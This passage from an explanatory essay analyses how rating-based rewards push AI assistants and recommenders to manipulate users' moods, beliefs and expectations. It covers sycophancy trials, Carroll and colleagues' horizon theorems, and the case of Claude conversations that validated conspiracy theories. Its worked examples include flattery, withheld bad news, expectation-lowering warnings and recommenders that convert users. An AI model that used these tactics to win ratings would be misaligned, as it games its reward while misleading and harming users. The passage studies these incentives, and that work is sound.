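The distinction matters for training, even though a person who has become overconfident may not care whether a reward encouraged it, because training moves the policy toward whatever earns more reward. Suppose the assistant discovers a fourth message, more flattering than B, which leaves Maya elated with probability 0.95. Her expected rating for it is 8.85, so training on her ratings favours it over every other message. Training on the evaluator's original scores doesn't favour any particular mood. A policy trained that way could settle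 on A, on C or on an even mixture of them, which would leave her elated with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.3, and it would score 8 each time. As policies get better at finding effective messages, those trained on her ratings are likely to diverge further from those trained on the evaluator's scores.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, explain when removing the incentive is enough. They call a part of the world "manipulable" if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm, and "stable" if unmotivated influence is unlikely to do harm. Their example of something both manipulable and stable is a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but withstands random fumbling and even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others push them in many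 directions. If a mental state is stable, a reward that gives no incentive to influence it removes most of the danger.

They call influence "intentional" when a system has an incentive to control something and does influence it. This definition leaves open whether the system has anything like human intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) refines the idea by distinguishing which variables give a system reasons for its policy from which particular outcomes do. For a policy trained on Maya's ratings, the variable is her mood and the outcome is her elation.

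But mental states may not be stable. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulation of article recommendation taken from earlier work, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender received a reward of 1 for every click, satisfied users came back more often, and users grew more interested in whatever type of article they saw. They then changed the training so that the recommender got no credit for effects that passed through users' preferences. Preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they still drifted. Some drift occurred even when the recommender chose articles at random. Accurate recommendations also sped up the drift, because an accurate recommender shows people the same topic more often.

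The simulation was built so that exposure increases interest, so its results cannot show how much real readers change. They do show that people can still change when the incentive to change them is removed. Carroll and colleagues cite this simulation to justify counting side effects, arguing that many real domains do not appear to be stable. Farquhar and colleagues themselves describe a worse case, in which the articles that most interest someone, given their present views, also radicalise them. A recommender rewarded for interest would then reliably radicalise that reader, even though it received no reward for the radicalisation itself. Similarly, if an evaluator rewards courteous prose, that prose elates Maya even though the reward does not depend on her elation.

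Removing the incentive to change someone's mental state also removes any reward for improving it. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main point of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. A fixed evaluator of the assistant's text can reward an explanation that looks clear, but it gives no extra reward if the student understands it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback where nobody can say with confidence which changes are good. They prefer a system with no systematic incentive to manipulate preferences to one with an incentive to instil the "right" ones.

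### What the claim requires

Two conditions have to hold before anyone can say that a fixed evaluator pays nothing for changing the person.

1. The policy cannot alter the evaluator. No arrow may run from the assistant's messages to the evaluator's way of scoring.
2. Nothing the person says or does after the assistant's message enters the score, whether directly or through something else.

A formula easily meets the first condition, but a human reader may not if a persuasive text can sway them. Any evaluator who also reads the person's replies fails the second condition.

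The second condition includes actions because a score can depend on what someone does after the conversation. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. If everything is scored against his original ambition, the standard never changes, but the assistant is still rewarded for motivating him to become a poet.

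The words "through something else" matter once a conversation has more than one turn. Suppose Maya replies to the assistant's first message and her reply affects the second. The first message can then affect the score through her mood, her reply and the second message, even if the evaluator reads only the assistant's messages.

A perfect policy gains nothing from this path, because the score depends only on the assistant's text and the policy could write the highest-scoring series of messages whatever Maya replied. Everitt and colleagues make this point more generally. If every path from an event to the reward passes through the system's own later actions, the only reason to influence the event is to make it more informative about something else. That reason doesn't apply here either, because Maya's replies carry no information about a score that depends only on the assistant's text.

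An imperfect policy can still gain from changing the person. If it writes better criticism when Maya is cheerful, an opening compliment will tend to raise the score of its later messages, and training may reinforce the compliment for that reason. A developer could remove this incentive by scoring each message separately and giving earlier messages no credit for later scores. The evaluator would also have to judge each message without reading Maya's replies, which is difficult when the message answers one of them.

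## Which changes in a person raise the rating they give?

Researchers have evidence that messages change people and that such changes affect ratings, but few experiments provide evidence of both. Most trials compare two texts, such as a flattering reply and a critical one. If the flattering reply gets a higher rating, it may have changed the rater, or she may already have preferred flattery. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher has to give the same text to people in different states of mind, or at least measure raters' states of mind as well as collect their ratings.

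### Beliefs

A person rates the outcome she thinks she got. Suppose an assistant books her a hotel beside a motorway and tells her it is quiet. If she rates the assistant before she stays there, she will rate it as if it had booked a quiet hotel.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 participants picked a book, some of them while talking to a chatbot that tried to steer their choice. Afterwards, their confidence that the book was a good fit did not differ significantly between the five conditions. A system trained on these ratings would therefore not be penalized for steering people.

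An assistant can also leave a false belief uncorrected by choosing which true things to mention. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a rule about numbers, which was that they were even, while chatbots gave them examples. Ordinary chatbots behaved like ones instructed to confirm the participant's guess, and they didn't have to say anything false to do this because they could choose examples that fit the guess. Participants who received random examples of the rule discovered it 29.5% of the time, nearly five times as often as those with the ordinary chatbot.

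In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured beliefs and ratings together in two experiments about personal conflicts. They added a third when they published the work in *Science* (2026). In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma that someone had posted to a Reddit forum, where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what the poster had done. In the other experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

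The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the reply | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, varying the tone | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dilemma, varying the stated source | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

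Participants' convictions changed more than their ratings did, and those convictions also affected what they wrote. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received disapproving responses apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. In the 2025 version, Cheng and colleagues report that participants called the approving model objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one, so many of them apparently thought they were rating an honest assessment.

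But none of this shows that the new conviction caused the higher rating. A participant might give a higher rating because she enjoyed the support and, separately, become surer of herself. The trials also had no neutral condition, so disapproval may have lowered the ratings as much as approval raised them. Cheng and colleagues say they left it out because people often took replies meant to be neutral as implicit approval.

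The second experiment in the table includes a cleaner test. The team told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had, although the replies were identical. Those who believed a person had written it rated its quality 0.64 points higher. In the notation R(h, m), the text h was the same, but the belief that formed part of m differed, and so did the rating. This is direct evidence that people's ratings can depend on what they believe as well as on what they read. It doesn't show that an assistant could create such a belief during a conversation, because the experimenters told participants who had written the reply beforehand.

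### Agreement compared with neutrality

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added the missing neutral condition. Their neutral assistant drafted a reply, and the model then removed any validating language in a second pass. In the main trial, 1,364 people either had no AI or held 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant. The conversations covered subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

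People with the sycophantic assistant found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one did, and felt better after them. But they were not detectably more certain of their views than the neutral group, only more certain than people whose assistant challenged them. This suggests that a change of belief was not the main reason for their higher ratings. A single-session experiment with 391 people slightly complicates this conclusion, because participants credited the sycophantic assistant with making them more certain (by 0.39 standard deviations), though not with giving them more information.

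One result over the three weeks does look like a lasting change in people. Participants felt more and more understood by the assistant, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one. The system kept no memory of earlier chats, so the increase must have come from a change in the participants. They may have grown fond of the assistant or learned to explain themselves better.

In another of the team's experiments, 500 people tried all three assistants, unlabeled, for three turns each and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Three turns leave little time for people to change, so this result is better evidence of a preference they already had than of a change in them.

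Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also found that ratings differed without a matching difference in how often people changed their opinions. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with GPT-5.4-mini under one of four sets of instructions. On five-point scales, people rated an "objective" version 0.78 points less respectful and 0.64 points less satisfying than the default one. People changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, and this rate did not differ significantly between versions. The default version already agreed with users so often that two openly sycophantic versions earned no higher ratings.

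Confidence may be an exception. It fell in 13.9% of the discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the default, though the overall difference between versions was only borderline significant after correction for multiple tests. Participants could have rated the objective assistant lower because it made them doubt themselves, or because they disliked its tone, which the instructions changed along with the amount of agreement.

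The trials have produced conflicting results on whether agreeable chatbots make people's existing views more extreme. In three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that they do (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, people enjoyed those conversations because of the validation. If so, the change of opinion may have accompanied the enjoyment without causing it.

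*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), by contrast, reports that conversations with an ordinary chatbot made people's choices less polarised. A more sycophantic chatbot, which was 58.7 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration if it favoured the person's initial leaning, left their choices about as polarised as the control group's. A rating can also reward an assistant for leaving a person unchanged, as it did when Maya arrived elated and the assistant kept her that way by withholding bad news.

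### Mood

Experimenters can change people's moods quite easily. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* lists films, stories, music and statements about oneself among the methods that work, and argues that mood depends on the accumulated effect of unexpected outcomes. A chatbot can tell stories, say flattering things about the user and surprise them pleasantly. If someone in a good mood rates more generously, as Maya did, each of these can raise a rating.

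The timing of a good moment may also affect the rating. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues argued that people judge a remembered episode largely by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to its length. In a simple version of this rule, the remembered value is the average of the peak and the end. Suppose a user's feelings during four turns are 5, 8, 5 and 4 out of 10. The peak is 8 and the end is 4, so she remembers the conversation as a 6. If the assistant adds a warm goodbye that feels like a 7, she remembers it as a 7.5, though the average over all turns rises only from 5.5 to 5.8.

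Users rated the bots in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for student teams building conversational bots, so the teams had a reason to try to influence users' impressions. *Tartan* (2018) describes a scripted goodbye in which the bot asked whether the user wanted to stop and then exchanged pleasantries. The paper hypothesises that users' opinions are fleeting and that a pleasant ending would leave a better impression. It also reports that users who used more positive words gave higher ratings, but a good conversation could produce both.

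*Viola* (2021), from a later entrant, tested the idea more directly by comparing final ratings with scores for how satisfied and how emotional users sounded at each turn. It found no correlation, whether it used the average, the best turn, the worst turn, the last turn or the last three turns. Software that estimates feelings from speech makes mistakes, so this doesn't refute the rule. But the results from these two bots don't establish that chatbot ratings follow the peak and the end.

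A better mood is often a good result. Someone frightened by a letter from the tax office may learn from an assistant that she owes nothing, and give the assistant a high rating out of relief. A student who comes to understand compound interest has good reason to be pleased. Flattery may do less good. In the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt better after sycophantic conversations, but their emotional well-being over the period was no better than that of people who used the other assistants. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contacts than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

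### Expectations

Someone who expects little is easier to please, and an assistant can influence how much she expects. The best-known formula for this comes from gambling. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had people make choices that won or lost them money, and repeatedly asked how happy they felt. The answers did not follow how much people had earned so far. They followed recent expectations and the gaps between those expectations and what happened. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, a study that uses the model, writes it as

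Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σⱼ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σⱼ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σⱼ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ,

where each sum runs over the trials j up to the present one, t. The terms are:

- w₀ is the person's baseline mood, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights.
- CR is a certain reward that the person chose instead of gambling.
- EV is the expected value of a gamble that the person chose.
- RPE, the reward prediction error, is the outcome of the gamble minus EV.
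- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes older trials count for less.

Expectation enters this formula twice. A high EV adds to happiness through w₂, because good prospects are pleasant, and subtracts from it through w₃, because the outcome then has more to live up to. If a person expected E and has just received R, the two terms add up to

w₂E + w₃(R − E) = w₃R − (w₃ − w₂)E.

Lowering the expectation therefore raises happiness only if w₃ is larger than w₂.

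Suppose an answer about Maya's business plan is worth 7 to her, she expected an 8, and w₂ is 0.3 and w₃ is 0.5. The answer contributes 0.3 × 8 + 0.5 × (7 − 8) = 1.9 to her happiness. If the assistant first warns her that the answer may not be much help, so that she expects only a 4, the same answer contributes 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × (7 − 4) = 2.7. The warning raises the contribution by 0.8 without improving the answer. If the two weights were swapped, the warning would lower the contribution by 0.8.

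This calculation ignores the disappointment that the warning itself might cause. If she feels the drop from 8 to 4 as a prediction error of −4, and half of that feeling remains when she rates the answer, the disappointment lowers her rating by 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1 point, which more than cancels the gain. If only a quarter remains, it lowers her rating by half a point, and the warning still raises the rating overall.

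The formula has held up fairly well. Rutledge Lab's *An equation to predict happiness* reports that the results replicated with 18,420 players of a smartphone game, and FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a preregistered repeat from 2021 that mostly confirmed them. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) later revised which kind of surprise matters, finding that happiness in its tasks followed errors in predicting a reward's probability, which people needed for learning, rather than surprises about its size. On that account, a warning that the answer may not work at all should have more effect than a warning that it will be short. But all of these studies measured happiness during games, so using them to predict ratings of an assistant is an extrapolation.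 An honest warning can also be useful whatever it does to the rating, so an assistant that hasn't seen Maya's accounts ought to tell her that.

### Grading against past performance

An experiment with a virtual dog is closer to AI training because it measured the feedback people give a learner. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people recruited online to train the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each trainer that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and the dog behaved that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. After each step, trainers gave feedback on a slider that ran from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

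Trainers gave the same mediocre first step in that third round an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. On average, then, they rewarded the step after bad behaviour and punished it otherwise. They were grading the dog against its earlier behaviour, and MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback "policy-dependent".

They model it with the advantage function, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Q is the total reward a learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, and V is the total it can expect if it follows that policy from the start. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of about +1 when the learner nearly always takes the worst action, and about −1 once the learner nearly always takes the best.

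Feedback of this kind is a sensible way to teach, and it causes trouble only if training treats it as an ordinary reward to accumulate. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier findings that doing so often produces "positive reward cycles", in which a learner keeps collecting praise without learning the task. For example, if a trainer praises each recovery more than she punishes each lapse, the learner can keep increasing its total reward by lapsing and recovering indefinitely. Their algorithm, COACH, avoids this by treating each piece of feedback as a measure of how much better or worse the action was than the learner's usual behaviour.

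Whether the dog experiment shows a mental-state-dependent reward depends on what counts as the transcript. If the transcript covers only the third round, identical transcripts received different scores because the trainers had different expectations. If it covers all three rounds and what the trainers heard about the dog, it records what led to those expectations, and an outside annotator who read everything might grade the step as the trainers did. Chatbot logs are usually closer to the third-round transcript because they leave out a returning user's earlier conversations.

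### Thumbs up in ordinary use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a team led from Anthropic, used automated tools to examine 1.5 million real conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common, a severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

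The team then examined conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs up more often than the baseline rate for all three kinds. In some of the conversations the study describes, the assistant confirmed elaborate stories of persecution or wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word.

This fits the idea that changing people raises the ratings they give, but cannot establish it. The tools estimated what a conversation might do to someone from the transcript alone, and the rated sample includes only users who chose to give feedback. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the result could reflect a weakness of short-term preferences or a robust human desire to defer to others. Somebody who gets the script they wanted for a difficult message may press thumbs up without having changed. The team also found that a reward model trained to favour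 helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more disempowerment potential. The reward model has no mood that a reply could improve, so at least part of the appeal seems to lie in the text.

The study contains some evidence that people changed. Some users adopted and acted on conspiracy theories that the assistant had validated. Others sent messages the assistant had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it, in phrases such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs up given when they received the draft would have recorded only how they felt before sending it.

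## Does it matter when the person rates and how far ahead the policy plans?

Maya rated one message right after reading it. In a longer conversation, a developer could ask for a rating after every message, ask once at the end, or learn the person's standards beforehand and apply them throughout. The developer also decides how many later ratings count towards a message's score. Both decisions affect whether changing the person raises the policy's reward.

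### Three times to judge

In the paper that introduced the DR-MDP, Carroll and colleagues compare objectives by which of a person's successive mental states each one uses to score the conversation. Suppose a conversation has H steps, numbered 0 to H − 1. Let θ_t be the person's mental state at step t, and let r_t(θ) be the score that someone in state θ would give that step.

| Objective | Total reward | Similar way of collecting feedback |
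|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r_t(θ_t) | The person rates each message during the conversation |
| Final reward | Σ r_t(θ_H) | The person rates the whole conversation at the end |
| Initial reward | Σ r_t(θ₀) | The developer learns the person's judgements beforehand and freezes them |

The thumbs buttons in ChatGPT could supply ratings of the first kind. To illustrate initial reward, Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot for a man called Charlie. The developer trains a reward model on Charlie's current preferences, then trains the chatbot against it in long simulated conversations. If Charlie approves of unhealthy thought patterns when the developer asks him, the chatbot will learn to encourage them, even if he would have come to doubt them later.

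The matches in the table rest on assumptions that Carroll and colleagues list in an appendix. The transcript, which serves as the state, must contain enough information to determine the rater's mental state. The same messages must affect different people's mental states in the same way, so that the developer can pool their ratings. Training must cover the situations and mental states of future users, and the reward model must be accurate across them. Final reward also requires that all conversations have the same length, and initial reward requires that asking people about their preferences doesn't change those preferences.

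The two café afternoons break the first assumption, because the transcript was the same but the mood was different. A reward model trained on both ratings could only learn a blend of them. Carroll and colleagues expect real training to produce such mixtures of moods and people, and a mixture may not match any state a person could be in. They think it would probably still reward unwanted influence, and they consider the neat matches the favourable interpretation.

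### Bob and the conspiracy theories

How a person rates content can depend heavily on their mental state at the time. For example, Bob dislikes conspiracy content until the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist. At each step, the system either shows him the content, which puts him in the influenced state, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. He scores the content −100 in his natural state and 100 in his influenced state. Suppose he scores inaction 0 in his natural state.

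If the system shows Bob the content at all H steps, its real-time reward is −100 for the first step and 100 for each later one, for a total of −100 + 100(H − 1). The table gives the total under each objective when Bob starts in his natural state. Doing nothing always earns 0.

| Number of steps | Real-time reward | Final reward | Initial reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 200 | −200 |
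| 3 | 100 | 300 | −300 |

Under real-time reward, influence scores lower than inaction over one step, the same over two and higher over three or more. It would still take three steps for influence to score higher if inaction earned 10 a step, because influence would score 0 against 20 over two steps and 100 against 30 over three. Under final reward, influence scores higher even over one step, because the converted Bob judges every step, including the one that converted him, and his original objection isn't counted.

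The delay under real-time reward depends on exactly when Bob rates. The formula scores each step using θ_t, his state before the content takes effect. A real user rates a message after reading it, when it may already have changed her, as happened with Maya. If the content converts Bob before he rates it, every step earns 100 from the start, so rating each message rewards influence as quickly as rating once at the end.

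Bob wants the system to do different things in his two states, but real-time reward can favour influence even when a person's preference is the same in both. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person scores inaction 5 and influence 0 in one state, and inaction 25 and influence 20 in the other, so she prefers inaction in both. Influence moves her to the state where both actions score 20 points higher, so the best policy influences her at every step except the last. Over three steps it earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while inaction throughout earns 15. A good mood that raised every rating by the same amount would have this effect.

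With the same numbers and a single rating at the end, the best policy leaves her alone until the last step and then influences her, for a total of 25 + 25 + 20 = 70. A final rating can therefore concentrate the reward for improving someone's mood at the end of the conversation.

One could defend real-time reward by arguing that if Bob really gains 100 a step from his new interest, the system should convert him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument adds scores across time and assumes that 100 points from one state of mind equal 100 from another, and that philosophers and economists dispute both steps. Bob also couldn't protect himself by objecting more strongly in longer conversations, because his converted self could inflate his enthusiasm in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

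### Why freezing the judgement isn't enough

Initial reward protects Bob if the developer records his judgements while he is in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when they are recorded, the content earns 100 at every step and the best policy keeps showing it. If he recovers by chance, the policy converts him again, regardless of what he now wants. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again later may not help, because he will give the same answers while the system keeps him in the influenced state.

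Lock-in can also prevent people from discovering new tastes. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a player who cares about the score and about delivering plates. Doing a task makes her enjoy it more, so delivering one onion would leave her caring equally about onions and plates. She might then deliver fewer plates, which her original self would judge to be worse. A robot trained on that judgement is rewarded for blocking her way to the onions, even when delivering one would improve the score.

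In Bob's case, the frozen evaluator rewards the system for showing the content, whether or not it converts him. His relapse is a side effect, and the system has no instrumental control incentive on his mental state. But a frozen evaluator can also reward a change in the person directly, as it did with Derek, the aspiring poet.

Carroll and colleagues call Derek's case the "writer's curse". He won't pursue his ambition unless the assistant motivates him. The best policy under initial reward motivates him, then keeps encouraging him after he has come to dislike the writer's life, even though he would by then score each step −10. Different numbers could make his later unhappiness arbitrarily large without lowering the initial reward.

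Under final reward, the best policy encourages Derek at every step except the last. He then ends up with his old ambition and approves of all the poetry he was unhappy writing. Under real-time reward, the best policy leaves him alone. So real-time reward gives the better result for Derek and the worse one for Bob. Initial reward does the opposite if the developer questions Bob early enough.

Carroll and colleagues give another example that shows the mechanism more clearly, though they admit it is less plausible. A man drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can get him to drink two only by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. His original self would score the result 0, the best possible, but his anxious self scores it −5. Even with a fixed evaluator, the assistant can get the best score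 only by changing the man's aims.

### How a longer horizon changes the incentive

The *optimisation horizon* is the number of steps whose rewards count in training. In Bob's case, a longer horizon makes influence worthwhile because the later approval outweighs the initial objection. Farquhar and colleagues give a physical example, where a program can either take a long path or push a person off a shorter one into a river. Pushing carries a penalty, so it is worthwhile only if training also counts the reward for then taking the short path.

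Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result, their Theorem 1, for real-time reward. It applies to models with two mental states, θ_u (unchanged) and θ_c (changed), a finite number of external states and no randomness. The person starts in θ_u, can reach θ_c only if the system takes a particular action, and can't return. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average reward per step that policy π earns in the long run from external state s and mental state θ. Suppose that some policy π satisfies

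r̄(π, s′, θ_c) − max r̄(π_u, s₀, θ_u) > ε,

where s₀ is the starting state, s′ is the state just after the influence, ε is a positive number and the maximum covers every policy π_u that never changes the person. Then, over a sufficiently long horizon, every optimal policy changes the person.

The proof works because the policy loses a limited amount of reward in reaching θ_c, while the advantage of being there keeps accumulating. Suppose the policy loses 5 rating points in total while changing a user, who then rates every message 0.1 points higher. It recovers the loss after 50 further messages. A smaller advantage would take longer, but without a limit on the horizon it would eventually make up for any fixed loss.

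Theorem 1 adds rewards without discounting. If each reward counts for only 95% as much as the one before, all the later gains of 0.1 are together worth at most 0.1 × 0.95/0.05 = 1.9 points. That is less than the 5 points lost, so discounting can remove this incentive even in an endless conversation.

The horizon also limits which kinds of influence a policy can learn. If winning a user's trust takes ten messages, a policy trained on five-message episodes can't learn to do it. A longer horizon lets the policy learn more kinds of influence, including helpful ones such as teaching a difficult concept.

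But a longer horizon can also make influence less attractive, because training then counts any later loss of reward. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender can show a user news or clickbait. Clickbait gets more reward immediately but leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers later rewards. When training counts only the next reward, the best policy shows clickbait to any user who is not yet disillusioned. With a longer horizon, the best policy normally shows news. A longer horizon could likewise discourage flattery if Maya's accountant told her that the praise was unfounded and she stopped trusting the assistant.

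The last step of an episode remains a problem because training ignores everything after it. In a two-step episode, the best policy shows news and then clickbait. A policy that plans two steps ahead at every choice never reaches a last step, so it shows only news.

The incentive can appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one of the paper's constructed cases, leaving a person alone earns 1 per step, while influencing them earns −10 twice, then 9, then 8, and so on, falling by 1 each step. At a horizon of one step, the system can't change the person. At two to five steps it can, but doing so earns less in total than leaving them alone. Influence is optimal at horizons from 6 to 15 steps and stops being optimal at 16. A developer could therefore create this incentive either by raising the horizon from 4 to 10 or by cutting it from 20 to 10.

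### The dispute over short horizons

Researchers had reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether short or long horizons are safer. Carroll and colleagues cite Krueger and colleagues' *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) as an argument for *myopic* systems, whose training counts only the next reward. They cite Farquhar and colleagues, and Everitt and colleagues' work on agent incentives, for examples in which one step is enough to create an incentive for influence. They also cite a 2019 talk on YouTube's recommender in which Chen suggested that a longer horizon could remove some incentives.

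All three positions can be right about different kinds of influence. Myopia helps when influence takes several steps or raises the reward late, but not when it raises the reward immediately, as clickbait does. A longer horizon helps with immediate influence only if the harm eventually lowers the reward, and a user who never discovers that an assistant misled her may keep giving it high ratings.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al.) doesn't treat myopia as a guarantee either. It calls an incentive *hidden* if a learner would not learn the rewarded behaviour at better than chance, even with unlimited capacity and experience. The paper says hiding an incentive can be useful but warns that a seemingly harmless change to the learning algorithm can reveal it and sharply change the system's behaviour. It therefore proposes small "unit tests" to check whether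 an algorithm hides the incentive.

Whether a system is myopic can depend on what counts as a step. Carroll and colleagues note that the usual training of chatbots on human comparisons is myopic if a step is a whole reply, because it scores only the next reply. If a step is a single word, or part of one, the same training looks more like giving a reward at the end of a long episode, because the annotator judges after reading everything.

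Retraining can also lengthen the horizon unintentionally. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that chooses one video at a time, always picking the one with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, a measure YouTube was using in 2016. The prediction includes what the user watches afterwards, so it depends on the recommender's later choices. If the developer repeatedly deploys the system and updates the predictions with the new data, the process amounts to a standard method for finding the best long-term policy, and it succeeds if the predictions are accurate enough.

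By the same reasoning, a chatbot trained one reply at a time on the predicted chance that a user returns next week would have an effective horizon of at least a week. But real predictions contain errors, and users change between updates. Carroll and colleagues say nobody has yet studied how much such complications weaken a system's ability to influence people.

They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence. They report that YouTube successfully tested a longer horizon as a remedy for clickbait, but the same change could in principle lead a recommender to form addictive habits in users because doing so increases its reward. Whether real recommenders learn such strategies is still an open question. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping how far a person's preferences may shift, both at each step and in total over the horizon.

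## What if the transcript contains the person's own replies?

Most transcripts contain the person's replies, and her mental state affects what she writes. A fixed evaluator that reads those replies can therefore reward the assistant for changing her mental state.

The score is still a transcript-dependent reward. But training pushes the policy towards messages with a high expected score, and the expected score depends on which replies a message is likely to draw. If h′ is the transcript after the message a and the reply o, the policy can expect

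E[R | h, a] = Σₒ P(o | h, a) R(h′).

Here P(o | h, a) is the probability of the person's reply. If the evaluator gives warm replies higher scores, a message that puts her in a state where she writes them has a higher expected score.

### Maya says thank you

Suppose the evaluator that scores Maya's conversation now also reads her reply and adds 2 points if she thanks the assistant. She thanks it with probability 0.9 if she is elated and 0.4 if she is not. The scores for the assistant's text and the chances of elation don't change.

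| Message | Chance that Maya is elated | Chance of thanks | Score for the text | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: candid | 0.1 | 0.45 | 8 | 8.9 |
| C: candid, with an idle compliment | 0.5 | 0.65 | 8 | 9.3 |
| B: flattery | 0.8 | 0.80 | 5 | 6.6 |

For A, the chance of thanks is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45, which adds 0.9 points on average.

The compliment now raises the expected reward by 0.4, whereas it added nothing when the evaluator read only the assistant's text. The 0.4 is the bonus of 2, multiplied by the 0.5 that elation adds to the chance of thanks and by the 0.4 that the compliment adds to the chance of elation. If any of these three numbers were zero, the compliment would add nothing, even if the evaluator read everything Maya wrote. When the reward was her own rating, the same change in her mood added 1.2, so in this example the incentive through her reply is a third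 as strong.

Message C is now the only optimal message, and the score creates an instrumental control incentive on her mood. If she received C but had the mood that A would have produced, the expected total would fall from 9.3 to 8.9.

Flattery is still a bad choice for the policy. Its probability of drawing thanks is 0.35 higher than that of plain candour, but its text scores 3 points lower, so it earns a higher reward than A only if the bonus exceeds 3/0.35, or about 8.6. To earn a higher reward than C, it would need a bonus of more than 20. A developer who checked only whether the evaluator preferred flattery to candour would see no problem with a bonus of 2, although training would already favour the compliment.

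The policy can also get thanks without affecting Maya's mood. If it ends a message with "Let me know if that helped", she may write thanks out of politeness. The policy still gets the bonus, because the bonus depends only on what she wrote.

### Replies that are already in the log

Whether a policy can influence a reply depends on when the person wrote it. In one training set-up, the developer cuts off a logged conversation after one of the person's messages and has the policy write the next message. Any delighted replies already in the log are the same whatever the policy writes. If Maya had already thanked the assistant twice, the evaluator would add 4 points to each of the three scores, and their order would not change. The earlier replies may affect how the evaluator judges the new message, since a compliment can seem more fitting in a friendly conversation, but the policy can't make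 the logged conversation friendlier.

In the other set-up, the policy talks to a live or simulated person, so its first message influences the reply that it answers next. Williams and colleagues use both set-ups. In their therapy and politics environments, the policy writes one message in a situation that another language model generated beforehand. In their booking and advice environments, a simulated user writes back and the policy answers again. The reward in all four is a simulated rating rather than a score computed from the reply, but in the two longer environments the policy helps shape the conversation on which that rating is based.

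Training on logs doesn't always prevent the problem. If the developer rewards a logged message for the reply that came after it, the policy learns from reactions that an earlier system obtained. It can't influence those people, but it learns which kinds of message they thanked the system for and will send similar ones to new people. The only replies it can't learn to influence are those that came before the message being trained on.

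### Sentiment, laughter and length

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained chatbots on logged reactions of this kind. They had 14,232 pairs of a user's input and a bot's response, from conversations with more than 40 earlier bots. Most of their rewards came from the user's text:

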